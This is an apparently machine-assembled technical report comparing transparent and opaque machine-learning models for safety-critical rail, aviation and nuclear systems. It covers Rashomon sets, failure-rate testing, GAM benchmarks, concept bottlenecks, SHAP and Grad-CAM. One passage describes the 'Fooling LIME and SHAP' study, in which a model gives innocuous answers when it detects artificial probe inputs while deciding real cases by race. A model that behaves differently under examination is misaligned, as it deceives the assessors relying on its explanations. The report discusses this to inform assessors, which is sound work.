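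Rudin also criticises the usual evidence for the trade-off. A well-known chart from DARPA, the US military research agency, shows accuracy falling as explainability rises, but its axes have no units and it is not based on any dataset. Comparisons can also be unfair to transparent models. A popular 1984 algorithm builds decision trees one branch at a time without searching for the best tree overall, so a more accurate tree may exist. Newer algorithms do search for the best model overall. One of them, CORELS, found the best rule list for a criminal-justice dataset in under a minute, which suggests that the computing time is often manageable.

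People can also improve a model they understand. Rudin's team tried to predict electrical failures under the streets of New York City from records going back to the 19th century. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. But the power company's engineers could read the simple models, and their comments helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions significantly. This is one project, described by its leader, and a team with an opaque model might have found some of the same errors by other means. In *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) argue that a fair comparison would give both approaches the same development time, including time to study the opaque model with post-hoc methods.

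Rudin proposes that nobody should deploy an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a transparent one performs equally well. A weaker version would only require developers to report the accuracy of transparent alternatives. An assessor could already ask for that comparison in a safety case.

### The Rashomon set

To explain why simple models do so well, Rudin turns to an idea from the statistician Leo Breiman. Many quite different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a small margin θ of the lowest error in its class:

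Rashomon set = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

Here F is the class of models, L(f) is the error of model f on the training data, and f* is the model with the lowest error. If f* errs on 5% of cases and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model that errs on at most 6%. Rudin argues that when this set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, work out when that conclusion follows. They start with an artificial case in which the simple models are a random sample from a class of 100,000. If 1% of the class belongs to the Rashomon set, 526 simple models give at least a 99% chance that the best of them will perform about as well as the best model in the whole class. If only 0.1% belongs, the same chance requires 5,156 simple models.

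Real transparent models are not a random sample of the model class, and they might all lie in a part of it where no model is accurate. Semenova and colleagues therefore replace the assumption of random sampling with two conditions. Every model in the Rashomon set must have a simple model close to it, and a small change to a model must change its error only slightly. If both conditions hold and the Rashomon set contains many well-separated models, there are at least as many simple models with nearly the same accuracy.

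These conditions are hard to check. Some of the results also depend on the true Rashomon set, which engineers would have to calculate from every case that could arise. The paper acknowledges that nobody can do this and offers an indirect sign instead. If several different algorithms reach similar accuracy on the same data, the Rashomon set is probably large, and a search for a transparent model is likely to be worthwhile.

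Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, trace large Rashomon sets (many models about as good as the best one) to noise, meaning that the same inputs can lead to different outcomes. If a model is wrong on 2% of cases and 20% of the labels are then flipped at random, it disagrees with the label on 21.2% of cases. The variance of its error, p(1 − p), rises from 0.02 to 0.17, so a limited sample becomes a less reliable guide to new cases. The developer sees complex models do much worse on new data than on the training data and switches to a simpler class, where a larger fraction of the models are about as good as the best one. The researchers observed this last step on 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions, but they concede that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments.

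The usual size of the margin θ is a problem for a safety function. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) gives the typical margin as a 1 to 3% loss in accuracy. Suppose that one detector misses 1 obstacle in 10,000 and another misses 1 in 100. Their error rates on obstacles differ by less than one percentage point, so both could belong to the same Rashomon set, although the second misses a hundred times as many obstacles. An engineer could reduce θ to 0.00001, but far fewer models would then qualify, and they might not include a simple one.

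Noise also limits how accurate any model can be. If the same readings from a points motor precede a breakdown on one occasion in ten, no model can predict from those readings which occasions will end in one. A transparent model may be as accurate as the best opaque one here, but both are far too inaccurate for a function that has to work almost every time. The Rashomon argument is therefore more useful for predicting maintenance needs, where a mistake usually leads to an inspection or a delay, than for emergency braking.

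### Camera images

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, limits the argument to noisy problems. Image recognition is mostly not noisy, because a given photograph always has the same correct label, such as "chair". The Rashomon effect may be weaker on problems without much noise, and Rudin acknowledges that extremely complex neural networks dominate there.

Images are also difficult for transparent models because a short rule needs inputs that mean something on their own. "Axle temperature above 90°C" can be part of a useful rule, but the brightness of a single pixel cannot, because a person on the track may appear anywhere in the picture, at any size and in any clothing. Crook and colleagues point out that researchers spent decades designing image features by hand, and that networks which learned their own features then did far better. They conclude that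 some tasks probably depend on hidden patterns, combinations of inputs too complex for a simple model to capture. Rudin's earlier paper argues that if a pattern is important enough to improve an opaque model's predictions, a transparent model might find it too. This may still be possible for images, but after decades of failure it is a poor basis for designing a train.

Crook and colleagues also object that nobody has given a rigorous reason to expect large Rashomon sets, or simple models within them, in every field. This objection is slightly too strong, because Semenova, Rudin and Parr prove that simple models exist under stated conditions. But nobody has shown that images from a train's camera meet those conditions. Even where a transparent model exists, finding it could take too long, and a decision tree large enough to be accurate might no longer be readable. Crook and colleagues therefore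 describe a three-way trade-off between performance, explainability and development time.

For images, Rudin proposes a network with a prototype layer. During training, the network picks out parts of training images that are typical of each class, such as the head of a particular species of sparrow. It then classifies a new image by adding up how closely parts of it resemble these prototypes. The resemblances determine the answer, so they are not a post-hoc explanation. Rudin reports about the same accuracy as for the original networks. However, the earlier layers, which turn pixels into features that can be compared with the prototypes, are still a deep network. An engineer could see that the network matched a shape on the track to a prototype of a person, but might not be able to tell why it found the two similar. The model is therefore only partly transparent, if transparency means that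 a person can follow the model from input to output.

The accuracy lost by using a transparent model can thus differ between tasks on the same train. Whether someone is standing between the rails can be determined almost with certainty from a clear daylight image, but whether a passenger on the platform is about to step off the edge cannot be determined from any image. A simple model therefore has a better chance of matching a complex one on the second task. The sensor also matters, because the distances measured by a laser scanner are easier to use in a readable rule than pixels.

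### Whether testing could replace explanation

If an opaque model is more accurate on images, its developer might accept the opacity and try to prove by testing that the system is safe. If dangerous failures occur at random, at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn is about 3. A test of n hours without a dangerous failure therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than about 3/n per hour.

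SIL 4 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 10⁸ hours. Demonstrating that takes about 3 × 10⁸ hours without a failure, or 34,000 years for one train running day and night. A fleet of 1,000 trains would need 34 years. A single failure during the test would raise the total to about 4.7 × 10⁸ hours. Retraining the network would in principle restart the count, because the earlier hours were evidence about a different model.

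Less strict limits are more practical to test. With 1,000 trains, showing that a system meets a limit of one failure in 10⁷ hours would take about three and a half years. The AI could run on ordinary trains without controlling the brakes while a driver remained in charge. Someone would still have to establish what was on the track during all those hours, because an unnoticed miss would count as a success.

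In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini considered an assessor who starts with no opinion about a conventional program and then sees it run for n hours without failing. They calculated that its probability of surviving a further t hours is about n/(n + t), so a year without failure gives only an even chance of surviving the next year. To claim much more, the assessor needs good reasons for confidence before the test begins. They concluded that combining tests with other evidence helps, but not enough to validate the most extreme reliability claims about complex software.

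Engineers usually have prior evidence, such as design reviews and experience with similar systems, but how much it helps depends on the faults that might remain. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a system meets the limit of one failure in 10⁸ hours, and think there is a 10% chance that it has a serious fault. They then test it for 100,000 hours without a failure. If the fault would cause a failure every 10,000 hours on average, the probability that it exists falls from 10% to about 0.0005%. If it would cause one every million hours, the probability falls only to about 9%, which is still far too high for SIL 4. Engineers therefore have to rule out such rare faults almost entirely from prior evidence.

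A transparent model can provide better prior evidence, because an engineer can check a braking equation for every permitted speed and gradient. For neural networks, Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe certificates that guarantee the output will stay the same if the input changes by less than a stated amount. This rules out some failures without any test hours. However, a certificate applies only to small changes around a particular image, so it gives no assurance about an unfamiliar obstacle, and the unchanged output may be wrong.

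Redundancy is another reply, but it helps less when detectors tend to miss the same obstacles. If two detectors each miss 1 obstacle in 10,000 and fail independently, both will miss the same obstacle only once in 100 million, so engineers could test each detector against a modest target. Suppose instead that 99% of obstacles are easy and neither detector ever misses them, while each independently misses 1% of the harder ones. Each still misses 1 in 10,000, but both miss the same obstacle once in a million, which is a hundred times more often. John Knight and Nancy Leveson found the same problem in conventional software in a 1986 experiment. They had 27 programmers write the same program separately and ran each version on a million test cases, and the versions failed together much more often than independent programs would have. Combining a camera with radar should reduce the number of shared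 misses, but engineers would still have to measure how many remain.

Simulation can supply the test hours. If 10,000 computers each simulated train journeys at ten times real speed, they would cover 3 × 10⁸ hours in about four months. But the result would apply only to the simulated railway. If the simulator's designers never thought of a fallen tree covered in snow, the detector would pass without being tested on one. Simulation is better evidence of how a system handles known dangers than of how rarely unknown ones occur.

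### Accuracy per image and failures per hour

Engineers often compare a model's accuracy directly with these hazard rates, as Lefebvre Renard and colleagues do. Current models may well fail to meet the rates, but accuracy figures cannot show whether they do.

A detector's accuracy per image does not show whether it meets a limit of one failure in 10⁸ hours. If a camera takes ten images a second, a detector with 99% accuracy would get 360 of the 36,000 images wrong every hour. Most of these errors might be false alarms, which affect availability, and a missed image need not matter if the detector finds the obstacle a tenth of a second later.

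The comparison can also make a useless detector look excellent. Suppose an obstacle appears once every 10,000 hours and stays in view for ten seconds. At ten images per second, a detector that always reports a clear track would be wrong on only 100 of 360 million images, an accuracy of 99.99997%. But it would miss every obstacle, so its hazard rate would be 10⁻⁴ per hour, ten times the loosest limit for SIL 1.

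A valid conversion counts obstacles instead of images:

hazard rate = obstacles per hour × probability of missing an obstacle until it is too late to brake

If braking would still help for three seconds, the detector has 30 images in which to find the obstacle. If it had a 10% chance of missing the obstacle in each image, and the errors were independent, it would miss all 30 with a probability of 10⁻³⁰. Real errors are not independent, because a person in dark clothing at dusk is hard to detect in every image. If the detector can never recognise 1 obstacle in 500, however many images it has, but finds all the others, and there is one obstacle every 10,000 hours, the hazard rate is 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is within the SIL 2 range. A detector that misses the obstacle in a tenth of the images containing one could therefore be much safer than a detector with an overall accuracy of 99.99997%.

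This calculation assumes that the train brakes after a single positive image. If the detector also gave a false alarm on 1% of clear images, the train would brake so often that it would hardly move. Designers can require several positive images in a row before the train brakes, which prevents most false alarms but leaves less time to brake and makes misses more likely.

Counting misses per obstacle instead of per hour also makes testing easier. If an obstacle appears every 10,000 hours, a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour allows the detector to miss 1 obstacle in 1,000. About 3,000 independent trials without a miss would support, with 95% confidence, the claim that the detector meets this limit. Engineers could stage these trials on a test track instead of waiting 3 × 10⁷ hours for the obstacles to appear in service. The staged obstacles would have to resemble real ones, with the difficult kinds in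 the right proportions. Engineers would also need to know how often obstacles appear on the line. On a line with many level crossings, where an obstacle might appear every 100 hours, the same detector would have a hazard rate a hundred times higher.

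## Measured accuracy of transparent and opaque models

Training a transparent model and an opaque one on the same data, then testing both on cases neither has seen, is the most direct way to measure how transparency affects accuracy. The gap in accuracy is usually small or absent on tables of meaningful measurements, but larger on some image tasks. The largest comparisons mostly use data from other fields, such as ecology and house prices, so engineers have to judge how far the results apply to trains, aircraft and reactors.

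### Additive models on tabular data

Many recent comparisons use a generalised additive model (GAM) as the transparent side. A GAM gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

f(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g_k(x_k)

Suppose a GAM predicts the temperature of an axle bearing from the train's speed, its load and the air temperature. An engineer can plot a curve for each input, read off the three contributions and add them by hand. The curves can bend, so a GAM fits patterns that a straight line would miss. But a plain GAM cannot represent interactions, such as a load that heats the bearing only at high speed, so newer versions add a surface for some or all pairs of inputs.

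Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of generalized additive model (GAM) with seven other common models on 20 tabular datasets, half for yes-or-no classification and half for predicting a number. Five of the other models were opaque: three that combine many decision trees (random forests, XGBoost and CatBoost) and two neural networks. The remaining two were linear models and single decision trees. The team tuned the models extensively over 68,500 training runs and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

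Twenty datasets are too few to rank closely matched models. *OmniTabBench* (2026), a large benchmark for tabular data, drew random subsets of its datasets and ranked the models again on each one. With fewer than 50 datasets, the ranking changed drastically between subsets, and models that were not the best overall sometimes came first. The finding that GAMs are competitive depends less on the choice of datasets than a ranking does, but it needed checking on more data.

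In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) ran a GAM with pairwise surfaces on the 300 datasets of TALENT, a public benchmark. Even without tuning, it ranked 11th of 29 models on the 100 regression datasets and 7th of 32 on the classification datasets. Because ranks do not show how much the models differ in accuracy, the team also compared every model with a simple neural network. On average, the GAM did slightly better than the network.

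The model is harder to read than a plain GAM because it contains a surface for every pair of inputs. With 10 inputs, an engineer would have 10 curves and 45 surfaces to inspect. With 41 inputs there would be 820 surfaces, and few people could follow a prediction through all of them. Some of the curves and surfaces also bend sharply where there are no training data. An engineer can at least see this by plotting them beside the data, while the same problem is harder to see in an opaque model.

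*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviews 143 papers that tried both kinds of model on a total of 430 datasets. The original researchers preferred the neural network on 27% of the datasets and the generalised additive model (GAM) on 19%, judged them equal on 9%, and gave no clear verdict on the rest. Doohan and colleagues also analysed the reported scores and found that neither kind of model performed consistently better. Neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets, but this advantage shrank over the years.

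Most of the datasets and networks in the review were small. The median dataset had 1,400 cases and seven inputs. Among papers that reported network size, the median was 21 parameters, not counting the input layer, whereas a common image network has 138 million. The review is therefore good evidence about models trained on modest engineering datasets, but weak evidence about a modern network trained on millions of sensor records.

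Accuracy also depends on which transparent model is used. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested only transparent methods, on 137 regression datasets, where the model predicts a number, and 79 classification datasets. On the regression datasets, the best methods were usually the explainable boosting machine, a GAM that builds its curves from many small decision trees, and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. No method was reliably best on the classification datasets. A developer who concludes from one inaccurate decision tree that transparency reduces accuracy may have picked the wrong transparent model.

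Methods that search extensively for a small model took much longer to train. For embedded AI, this mostly affects the developer, since training happens before the model is installed on the train.

Billa and colleagues left out artificial datasets because many come from exact physical equations, which could favour methods that can recover such formulas. This makes sense for a general comparison, but brakes, pumps and heat exchangers also follow physical equations, so symbolic regression might do better on them than it did in the published ranking.

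A small loss of predictive power can also mean many more errors. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. Suppose that predictive power means improvement over guessing, that guessing is wrong half the time, and that the best complex model is wrong in 1% of cases. A simple model with 90% of that improvement would be wrong in 5.9% of cases, nearly six times as many.

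### Networks built to be transparent

Some researchers change a neural network's structure so that people can follow part of it. *XNNTab* (2025) does this for tabular data with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the network's internal values as a list of features, only a few of which are active in any one case. People can then try to work out what each feature stands for. The network beat ordinary transparent models on nearly every dataset. It matched the opaque models on two datasets and fell slightly behind XGBoost and random forests on another. *XNNTab* also compares the network with newer opaque networks, but it takes their scores from other papers, whose teams trained their models differently.

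Another design bases each prediction on similar past cases, which a person can look up. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026), the user can adjust how many training examples influence the answer. The most accurate settings drew on the equivalent of 11 to 29% of them. With 10,000 training examples, that is at least 1,100 cases, too many to serve as a useful explanation. Using fewer examples makes the prediction easier to inspect but loses some accuracy. Averaged over 55 datasets, the method was still about five percentage points more accurate than a standard method that looks up a similar number of neighbours. The improvement comes from a learned similarity measure, which is itself opaque.

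For images, a concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of human-named concepts, then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. On a train, the concepts might be "upright", "has legs" and "between the rails", and the answer might be "person on the track". An engineer could see which concept the model got wrong. Someone first has to label the concepts in the training images, which adds to the cost.

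Pang Wei Koh and colleagues tested this design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, using concepts such as wing colour. A standard network misidentified about 17.5% of the birds. The bottleneck model misidentified about 20% when the team trained both steps together and 24% when they trained them separately. Separate training gives more trustworthy explanations, because joint training can hide extra information in the concept scores. The bottleneck models were about as accurate as the standard network at grading arthritis in knee X-rays.

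The prototype networks that Rudin recommends, which compare parts of an image with typical examples, show a similar range. *This Looks Like That* (2019), which introduced them, reported that replacing a standard network with a prototype version reduced accuracy on bird photographs by at most 3.5 percentage points.

The self-enforcing network in Klüver, Greisbach and colleagues (2024), *A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems*, is also meant to be explainable by design. It estimates which safety integrity level a machine's safety system could reach. Experts first define how fully a system at each level should meet a list of requirements. A developer then enters how fully a new system meets them, and the network finds the closest level. Shapley values, the game-theory measure behind SHAP, indicate which requirements mattered most.

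One of the paper's authors works for TÜV Nord, a German testing and certification company, but the company has not necessarily certified the network. The network is trained on experts' judgements instead of sensor data, so it does not show whether a transparent network can control a machine as well as an opaque one. A useful test would compare its grades with those that independent assessors gave the same systems.

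### Intrusion detection, engine life and lineside signals

Aircraft broadcast their position, altitude and speed through ADS-B. The messages are neither encrypted nor authenticated, so an attacker can send false ones. In a master's thesis at Polytechnique Montréal, de Malefette (2025) trained a neural network to detect such attacks. The thesis, *Améliorer la confiance envers les outils d'IA pour sécuriser les communications avioniques*, uses data from 40 real flights, seven of them altered to simulate an attack. Some alterations added random noise, and others mixed in movements from another flight, either one landing at Lisbon or one that had traced a large Christmas tree over northern Europe.

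The network's input is a table with 25 meaningful columns rather than raw radio signals. De Malefette took five measurements, including altitude and ground speed, and summarised each over a short period with five statistics, such as its maximum and standard deviation. Transparent models usually do well on this kind of data. But de Malefette trained only a neural network, and explained it with SHAP, so the thesis does not establish that this task needs an opaque model. It describes the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability as an empirical fact and illustrates it with a schematic diagram, much like the DARPA chart that Rudin criticises.

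Some of its results suggest the opposite. When de Malefette reset the three most influential inputs to their normal values, the network's accuracy fell by about 90%, so a few inputs seem to determine most of the decision. On one flight, a moderate variation in altitude was enough to trigger an alert on its own. Little variation, as in cruise, had almost no effect, and large variation, as in a climb or descent, had a weaker effect than moderate variation. If SHAP described the network correctly, a small decision tree could express this pattern with two thresholds. Training one on the same 25 columns would be an easy way to test this.

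*Interpretable Prognostics with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Florent Forest, Katharina Rombach and Olga Fink, 2024) compared both kinds of model on another aviation task, predicting how much longer an engine can run before it fails. The data were simulated sensor readings from aircraft engines. The bottleneck models first identified which parts of the engine had begun to degrade, then used that to predict its remaining life. The researchers found these models as accurate as opaque networks or more accurate. A mechanic could inspect the suspected part and correct the model if it was wrong. However, the first step still used a neural network, so only the second was easy to follow.

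Reading lineside signals is a harder test for transparent methods because it starts from camera images. The French railway operator SNCF wants driverless trains to read its existing signals so that it does not have to rebuild them. Gardès and Fel describe SNCF's approach in *IA de Confiance pour le Train Autonome*, a set of slides from about 2021. The train looks up the next signal on a digital map, uses its position to work out where the signal should appear in the image, and analyses only that area. The map also lets the train detect when it has missed a signal.

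SNCF tried two ways of reading signal lights. One was histogram matching, a conventional technique that compares the mix of colours or brightness in the image with stored examples, in steps a person can follow. The other was a neural network that looks at a sequence of images. Histogram matching became much less reliable as the distance to the signal increased, while the network reached about 99%. Distance is critical because a ten-car passenger train travelling at 100 km/h needs about 500 metres to stop. From that far away, a lamp covers only a few pixels, which leaves little for histogram matching to compare. Gardès and Fel give no score for histogram matching, so the network's clear advantage can't be quantified.

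They also stress that 99% is far below what safety requires. If this figure means that the network misreads 1 signal in 100, then on a train that passes ten signals an hour, it would misread one every ten hours. Even if only 1 misreading in 100 turned a stop signal into permission to proceed, this would happen every 1,000 hours, which is 100,000 times the highest rate that SIL 4 allows. Neither the network nor the less accurate method could therefore be trusted to read signals alone.

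Several other railway and nuclear tasks look more like intrusion detection than signal reading. A faulty point machine, the motor that moves a set of points, may take longer to move them or draw more current than usual. Engineers also understand the measurements from track circuits, which detect trains by passing a current through the rails, and from a reactor's pressure and temperature sensors. The general results suggest trying a transparent model first on all of these tasks. Nuclear accident records are so scarce that developers have to rely heavily on simulators. Transparent and opaque models could both score well by learning the simulator's simplifications, so the comparison would not show which is better in a real plant.

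### Measurements and images

The table below sets the main comparisons side by side.

| Task | Data | Models compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| General tabular tasks (Kruschel and colleagues) | 20 datasets | Seven GAMs, five opaque models | No strict trade-off |
| General tabular tasks (Dimitriadis and colleagues) | 300 datasets | One GAM with pairwise surfaces, about 30 other models | GAM 11th of 29 and 7th of 32 |
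| General tabular tasks (Doohan and colleagues) | 430 datasets | GAMs, mostly small neural networks | No consistent winner |
| Remaining engine life (Forest and colleagues) | Simulated sensor readings | Concept bottleneck models, opaque networks | Bottleneck equal or better |
| Arthritis grading (Koh and colleagues) | Knee X-rays | Concept bottleneck models, standard network | About equal |
| Bird species (Koh and colleagues) | 11,788 photographs | Concept bottleneck models, standard network | 20 to 24% errors against 17.5% |
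| Lineside signals (Gardès and Fel) | Images from a train | Histogram matching, neural network | Network better at a distance, size of gap unknown |

These results broadly support Rudin's distinction between tabular data and images. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) adds that interpretability also means something different for images, because people may need a visual explanation instead of a rule.

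But the bottleneck models lost no accuracy on the X-rays, which are also images. Doctors already grade arthritis by a short list of visible signs, such as narrowing of the joint, so the concepts cover nearly everything the grade depends on. Identifying a bird's species may require details that nobody put on the list. The size of the accuracy gap therefore seems to depend partly on whether people can name the features that determine the answer.

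Naming a feature is not always enough to detect it. SNCF staff all know which lights make up a stop signal, but histogram matching still struggled to find those lights in images of distant signals. Crook and colleagues similarly point out that almost everyone learns to understand language, yet it has proved very hard to write down as rules.

In the bottleneck experiments, a person can follow only the last step, from concepts to answer, while a neural network still handles the step from pixels to concepts. The lineside comparison replaced that first step as well, and the transparent method did clearly worse. On the evidence so far, developers can often make the final decision transparent with little loss of accuracy, but should expect to lose much more if they also make the image recognition transparent. This evidence is thin, consisting of two image datasets and one set of slides, none of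 which involves people on a track.

### Rare errors

An average score can hide the errors that matter most. The papers reviewed by Doohan and colleagues reported root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error, more often than any other measure. Suppose one model's predictions of axle temperature are always wrong by 1°C, while another's are exactly right 9,999 times out of 10,000 and wrong by 100°C once. Both models have a root mean square error of 1°C, but only the second could miss a bearing that is about to fail.

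Classification scores can also hide failures on rare cases. In a second experiment, de Malefette trained a network to sort computer-network traffic into normal connections and four kinds of attack, and it classified more than 90% of the test cases correctly. Two of the attack types were rare in the data, including one that gives an ordinary user full control of the system. Like the detector that always reports a clear track, a model could miss every attack of that type and lose almost no accuracy. A transparent model and an opaque one could therefore have the same average accuracy even if one of them failed to detect the most serious attack.

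Small test sets make rare errors even harder to compare. The ADS-B data contain seven altered flights. If the flights are independent, a detector that caught all seven could still miss up to about 35% of similar attacks, at 95% confidence. Cutting each flight into many short periods adds test cases but no new attacks.

### Conditions that the training data do not cover

Most comparisons draw the training and test cases from the same source, so they do not show what happens when a system leaves its operational design domain. Dimitriadis and colleagues tested one version of this problem by cutting a connected region out of the middle of each dataset, training the models on the rest and testing them on the missing region. To make the test hard, they used a search algorithm to find regions that a simpler model predicted badly.

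The study compared its GAM with LightGBM, an opaque model that combines many decision trees, on 22 datasets. It measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that does no better than always predicting the average. The GAM's R² fell less than LightGBM's on 18 of the 22 datasets. On a dataset about aerofoil noise, it fell by 0.20, compared with 0.33 for LightGBM. The GAM's average advantage was 0.25, but two datasets account for more than half of that, and the median was only 0.12.

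Smooth curves may explain the result. A GAM continues its curve across the gap, while a model made of decision trees predicts in steps and cannot place a step where there are no data. This is encouraging for transparent models, but the result excludes 13 datasets on which both models scored no better than the average, and a GAM's curve across a gap can still be wrong.

The test was also milder than many real departures from the domain. The missing regions lay inside the range of the data, whereas a train may run in colder weather or heavier snow than any in the training data. The team also did not test what happens when a misleading pattern disappears, as when the network that had learned to associate bears with snow is shown a bear on grass. A transparent model can learn a misleading pattern too, but an engineer is more likely to notice it before the train runs.

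### Uneven tuning

Every model has settings that its developer must choose, such as the depth of a tree or the number of layers in a network. If a team tries 500 combinations of settings for one model and five for another, the measured difference in accuracy may reflect the tuning more than the models. In *OmniTabBench*, a basic neural network was not competitive until the researchers tuned it well. Comparing a transparent model with an untuned network therefore understates the accuracy lost by choosing the transparent model.

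The bias can also run the other way. Dimitriadis and colleagues did not tune their GAM, so a tuned version might have ranked higher. Billa and colleagues warn that researchers who introduce a new method through a comparison can unintentionally favour it. This concern applies to most of the new transparent models described above, including the GAM with pairwise surfaces and XNNTab.

Doohan and colleagues found signs that choices about preparation and tuning matter a great deal. After they allowed for the size of the data, the field and other recorded features, 76 to 97% of the remaining variation in results lay between papers rather than within them, depending on the measure of accuracy. Some of this arises because datasets in the same paper are often similar, but some is probably due to differences in preparation and tuning. The reviewers could not separate the two because most papers did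 not report how the models were tuned, and only 35% of the comparisons gave the full size of the network.

An assessor who receives a comparison of transparent and opaque models in a safety case should ask how many settings the developer tried for each model, and whether anyone used the test data to choose among them. The assessor should also ask how many hazards of each kind each model missed, since these counts can differ greatly between two models with the same average.

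## Tests of explanations on models and on operators

When an opaque model is clearly more accurate, as it often is on camera images, its developer may want to keep it and add post-hoc explanations to meet a demand for explainability. These explanations help only if they match what the model computed and improve the decisions of the people who use them. Researchers have run many experiments on whether explanations match the model, but far fewer on whether they help pilots, controllers and other operators make better decisions.

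### How SHAP divides an output

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP takes the difference between a model's output for one case and its average output, and assigns each input feature a share of that difference. It calculates the shares with a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players.

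Suppose a model estimates the probability that a point machine will fail within a week. It uses two features, the current the motor draws and the time the points take to move. The average output is 10%, but for one machine it is 60%. SHAP compares the outputs when different features are known:

| Known features | Model output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Motor current only | 30% |
| Movement time only | 20% |
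| Both | 60% |

Adding the current first raises the output by 20 percentage points, from 10% to 30%, while adding it after the movement time raises the output by 40 points, from 20% to 60%. SHAP averages the two increases and assigns 30 points to the current. The same calculation assigns 20 points to the movement time, so the two contributions add up to 50 points, the difference between 10% and 60%.

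With more features, SHAP averages over every order in which they could be added:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the contribution of feature i, n is the number of features, and v(S) is the output when only the features in the set S are known. The sum runs over every set S without feature i, and the fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

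Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so SHAP fills in each unknown feature with values from other cases and averages the outputs. Common versions choose these values without regard to the known features, which causes problems when features are correlated.

### Correlated features

Suppose two sensors, A and B, measure the temperature of the same axle bearing and always agree. Training happens to produce the model A + 10 × (A − B). The second term is zero in every real case, so the model outputs the temperature. The average reading is 40°C, and today both sensors read 90°C.

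SHAP calculates the contributions by combining today's reading from one sensor with the average reading from the other, a combination that never occurs in service. It attributes a 550-degree increase in the output to sensor A and a 500-degree decrease to sensor B. The net increase of 50 degrees is correct, but an engineer would wrongly conclude that the sensors pull strongly in opposite directions during normal operation. The result is still a useful warning, because the model's output would be badly wrong if one sensor failed.

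Another version of SHAP fills in only values that are compatible with the known features. This avoids impossible combinations, but it can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. If a model uses sensor A and ignores sensor B, but B's reading reveals A's, this version divides the credit equally between them. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Hugh Chen, Lundberg and colleagues conclude that the right version depends on the purpose. A version that credits unused sensors is unsuitable for an assessor who wants to know which sensors the model relies on.

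A dishonest supplier could also exploit the artificial cases. Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues built a model for *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) that decided real criminal-justice cases by race but gave innocuous answers when it detected an artificial case. SHAP often ranked an irrelevant feature as the most important. An assessor who receives only SHAP plots therefore has weaker evidence than one who can also run the model.

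Lefebvre Renard and colleagues want engineers to list and verify the mathematical assumptions behind an explanation whenever a safety argument or regulation depends on it. They also note that research on explanations concentrates on images, while railways rely heavily on tabular and time-series data, in which measurements are often correlated.

### How Grad-CAM colours an image

Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues introduced Grad-CAM in 2017 for convolutional networks, which scan an image with many learned filters. Each filter in the network's last convolutional layer produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that shows where the filter responded. To explain why a network reported a person, Grad-CAM takes the network's score for "person" and calculates how much it would change if each number in a feature map rose slightly. The average of these changes is the weight of that map. Grad-CAM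 then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together and replaces negative totals with zero:

heat map = max(0, Σ weightₖ × mapₖ)

Software enlarges the resulting grid to the size of the image and colours it.

The grid is often coarse. In a common type of network, an image 224 pixels wide produces a grid of seven by seven cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels. A person several hundred metres down the track may fill only a small part of one cell. The heat map could then show roughly where the network responded, but not whether it responded to the person or to a signal post beside them.

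Averaging can also put the colour in the wrong place. Suppose a feature map has two cells, and raising the number in the left cell by one would raise the score by 3, while raising the number in the right cell by one would lower it by 1. The average effect is 1, which Grad-CAM uses as the weight for both cells. If the left cell contains 0 and the right cell contains 5, Grad-CAM colours only the right cell, although that cell counted against the classification. Rachel Draelos and Lawrence Carin identified this fault in 2020 and proposed multiplying each cell's number by that cell's own effect before adding the maps together. The fault does not occur in networks that average each final feature map before computing the score, because every cell in a map then has the same effect on the score.

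Even a correctly placed heat map shows only where the network responded. If the map highlights a person's legs, the network could have reacted to their shape, their clothing or the contrast with the ballast.

### Checks of faithfulness

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained image network's parameters with random numbers, starting with the upper layers, nearest the output, and checked whether the heat maps used to explain the network changed. A network with random parameters has lost what it learned, so an explanation of it should look different. Grad-CAM's heat maps did change. Those from guided backpropagation hardly changed when the researchers randomised the upper layers, because the method mostly traced edges in the image. An engineer could easily mistake such a heat map for evidence that the network had found the outline of a train.

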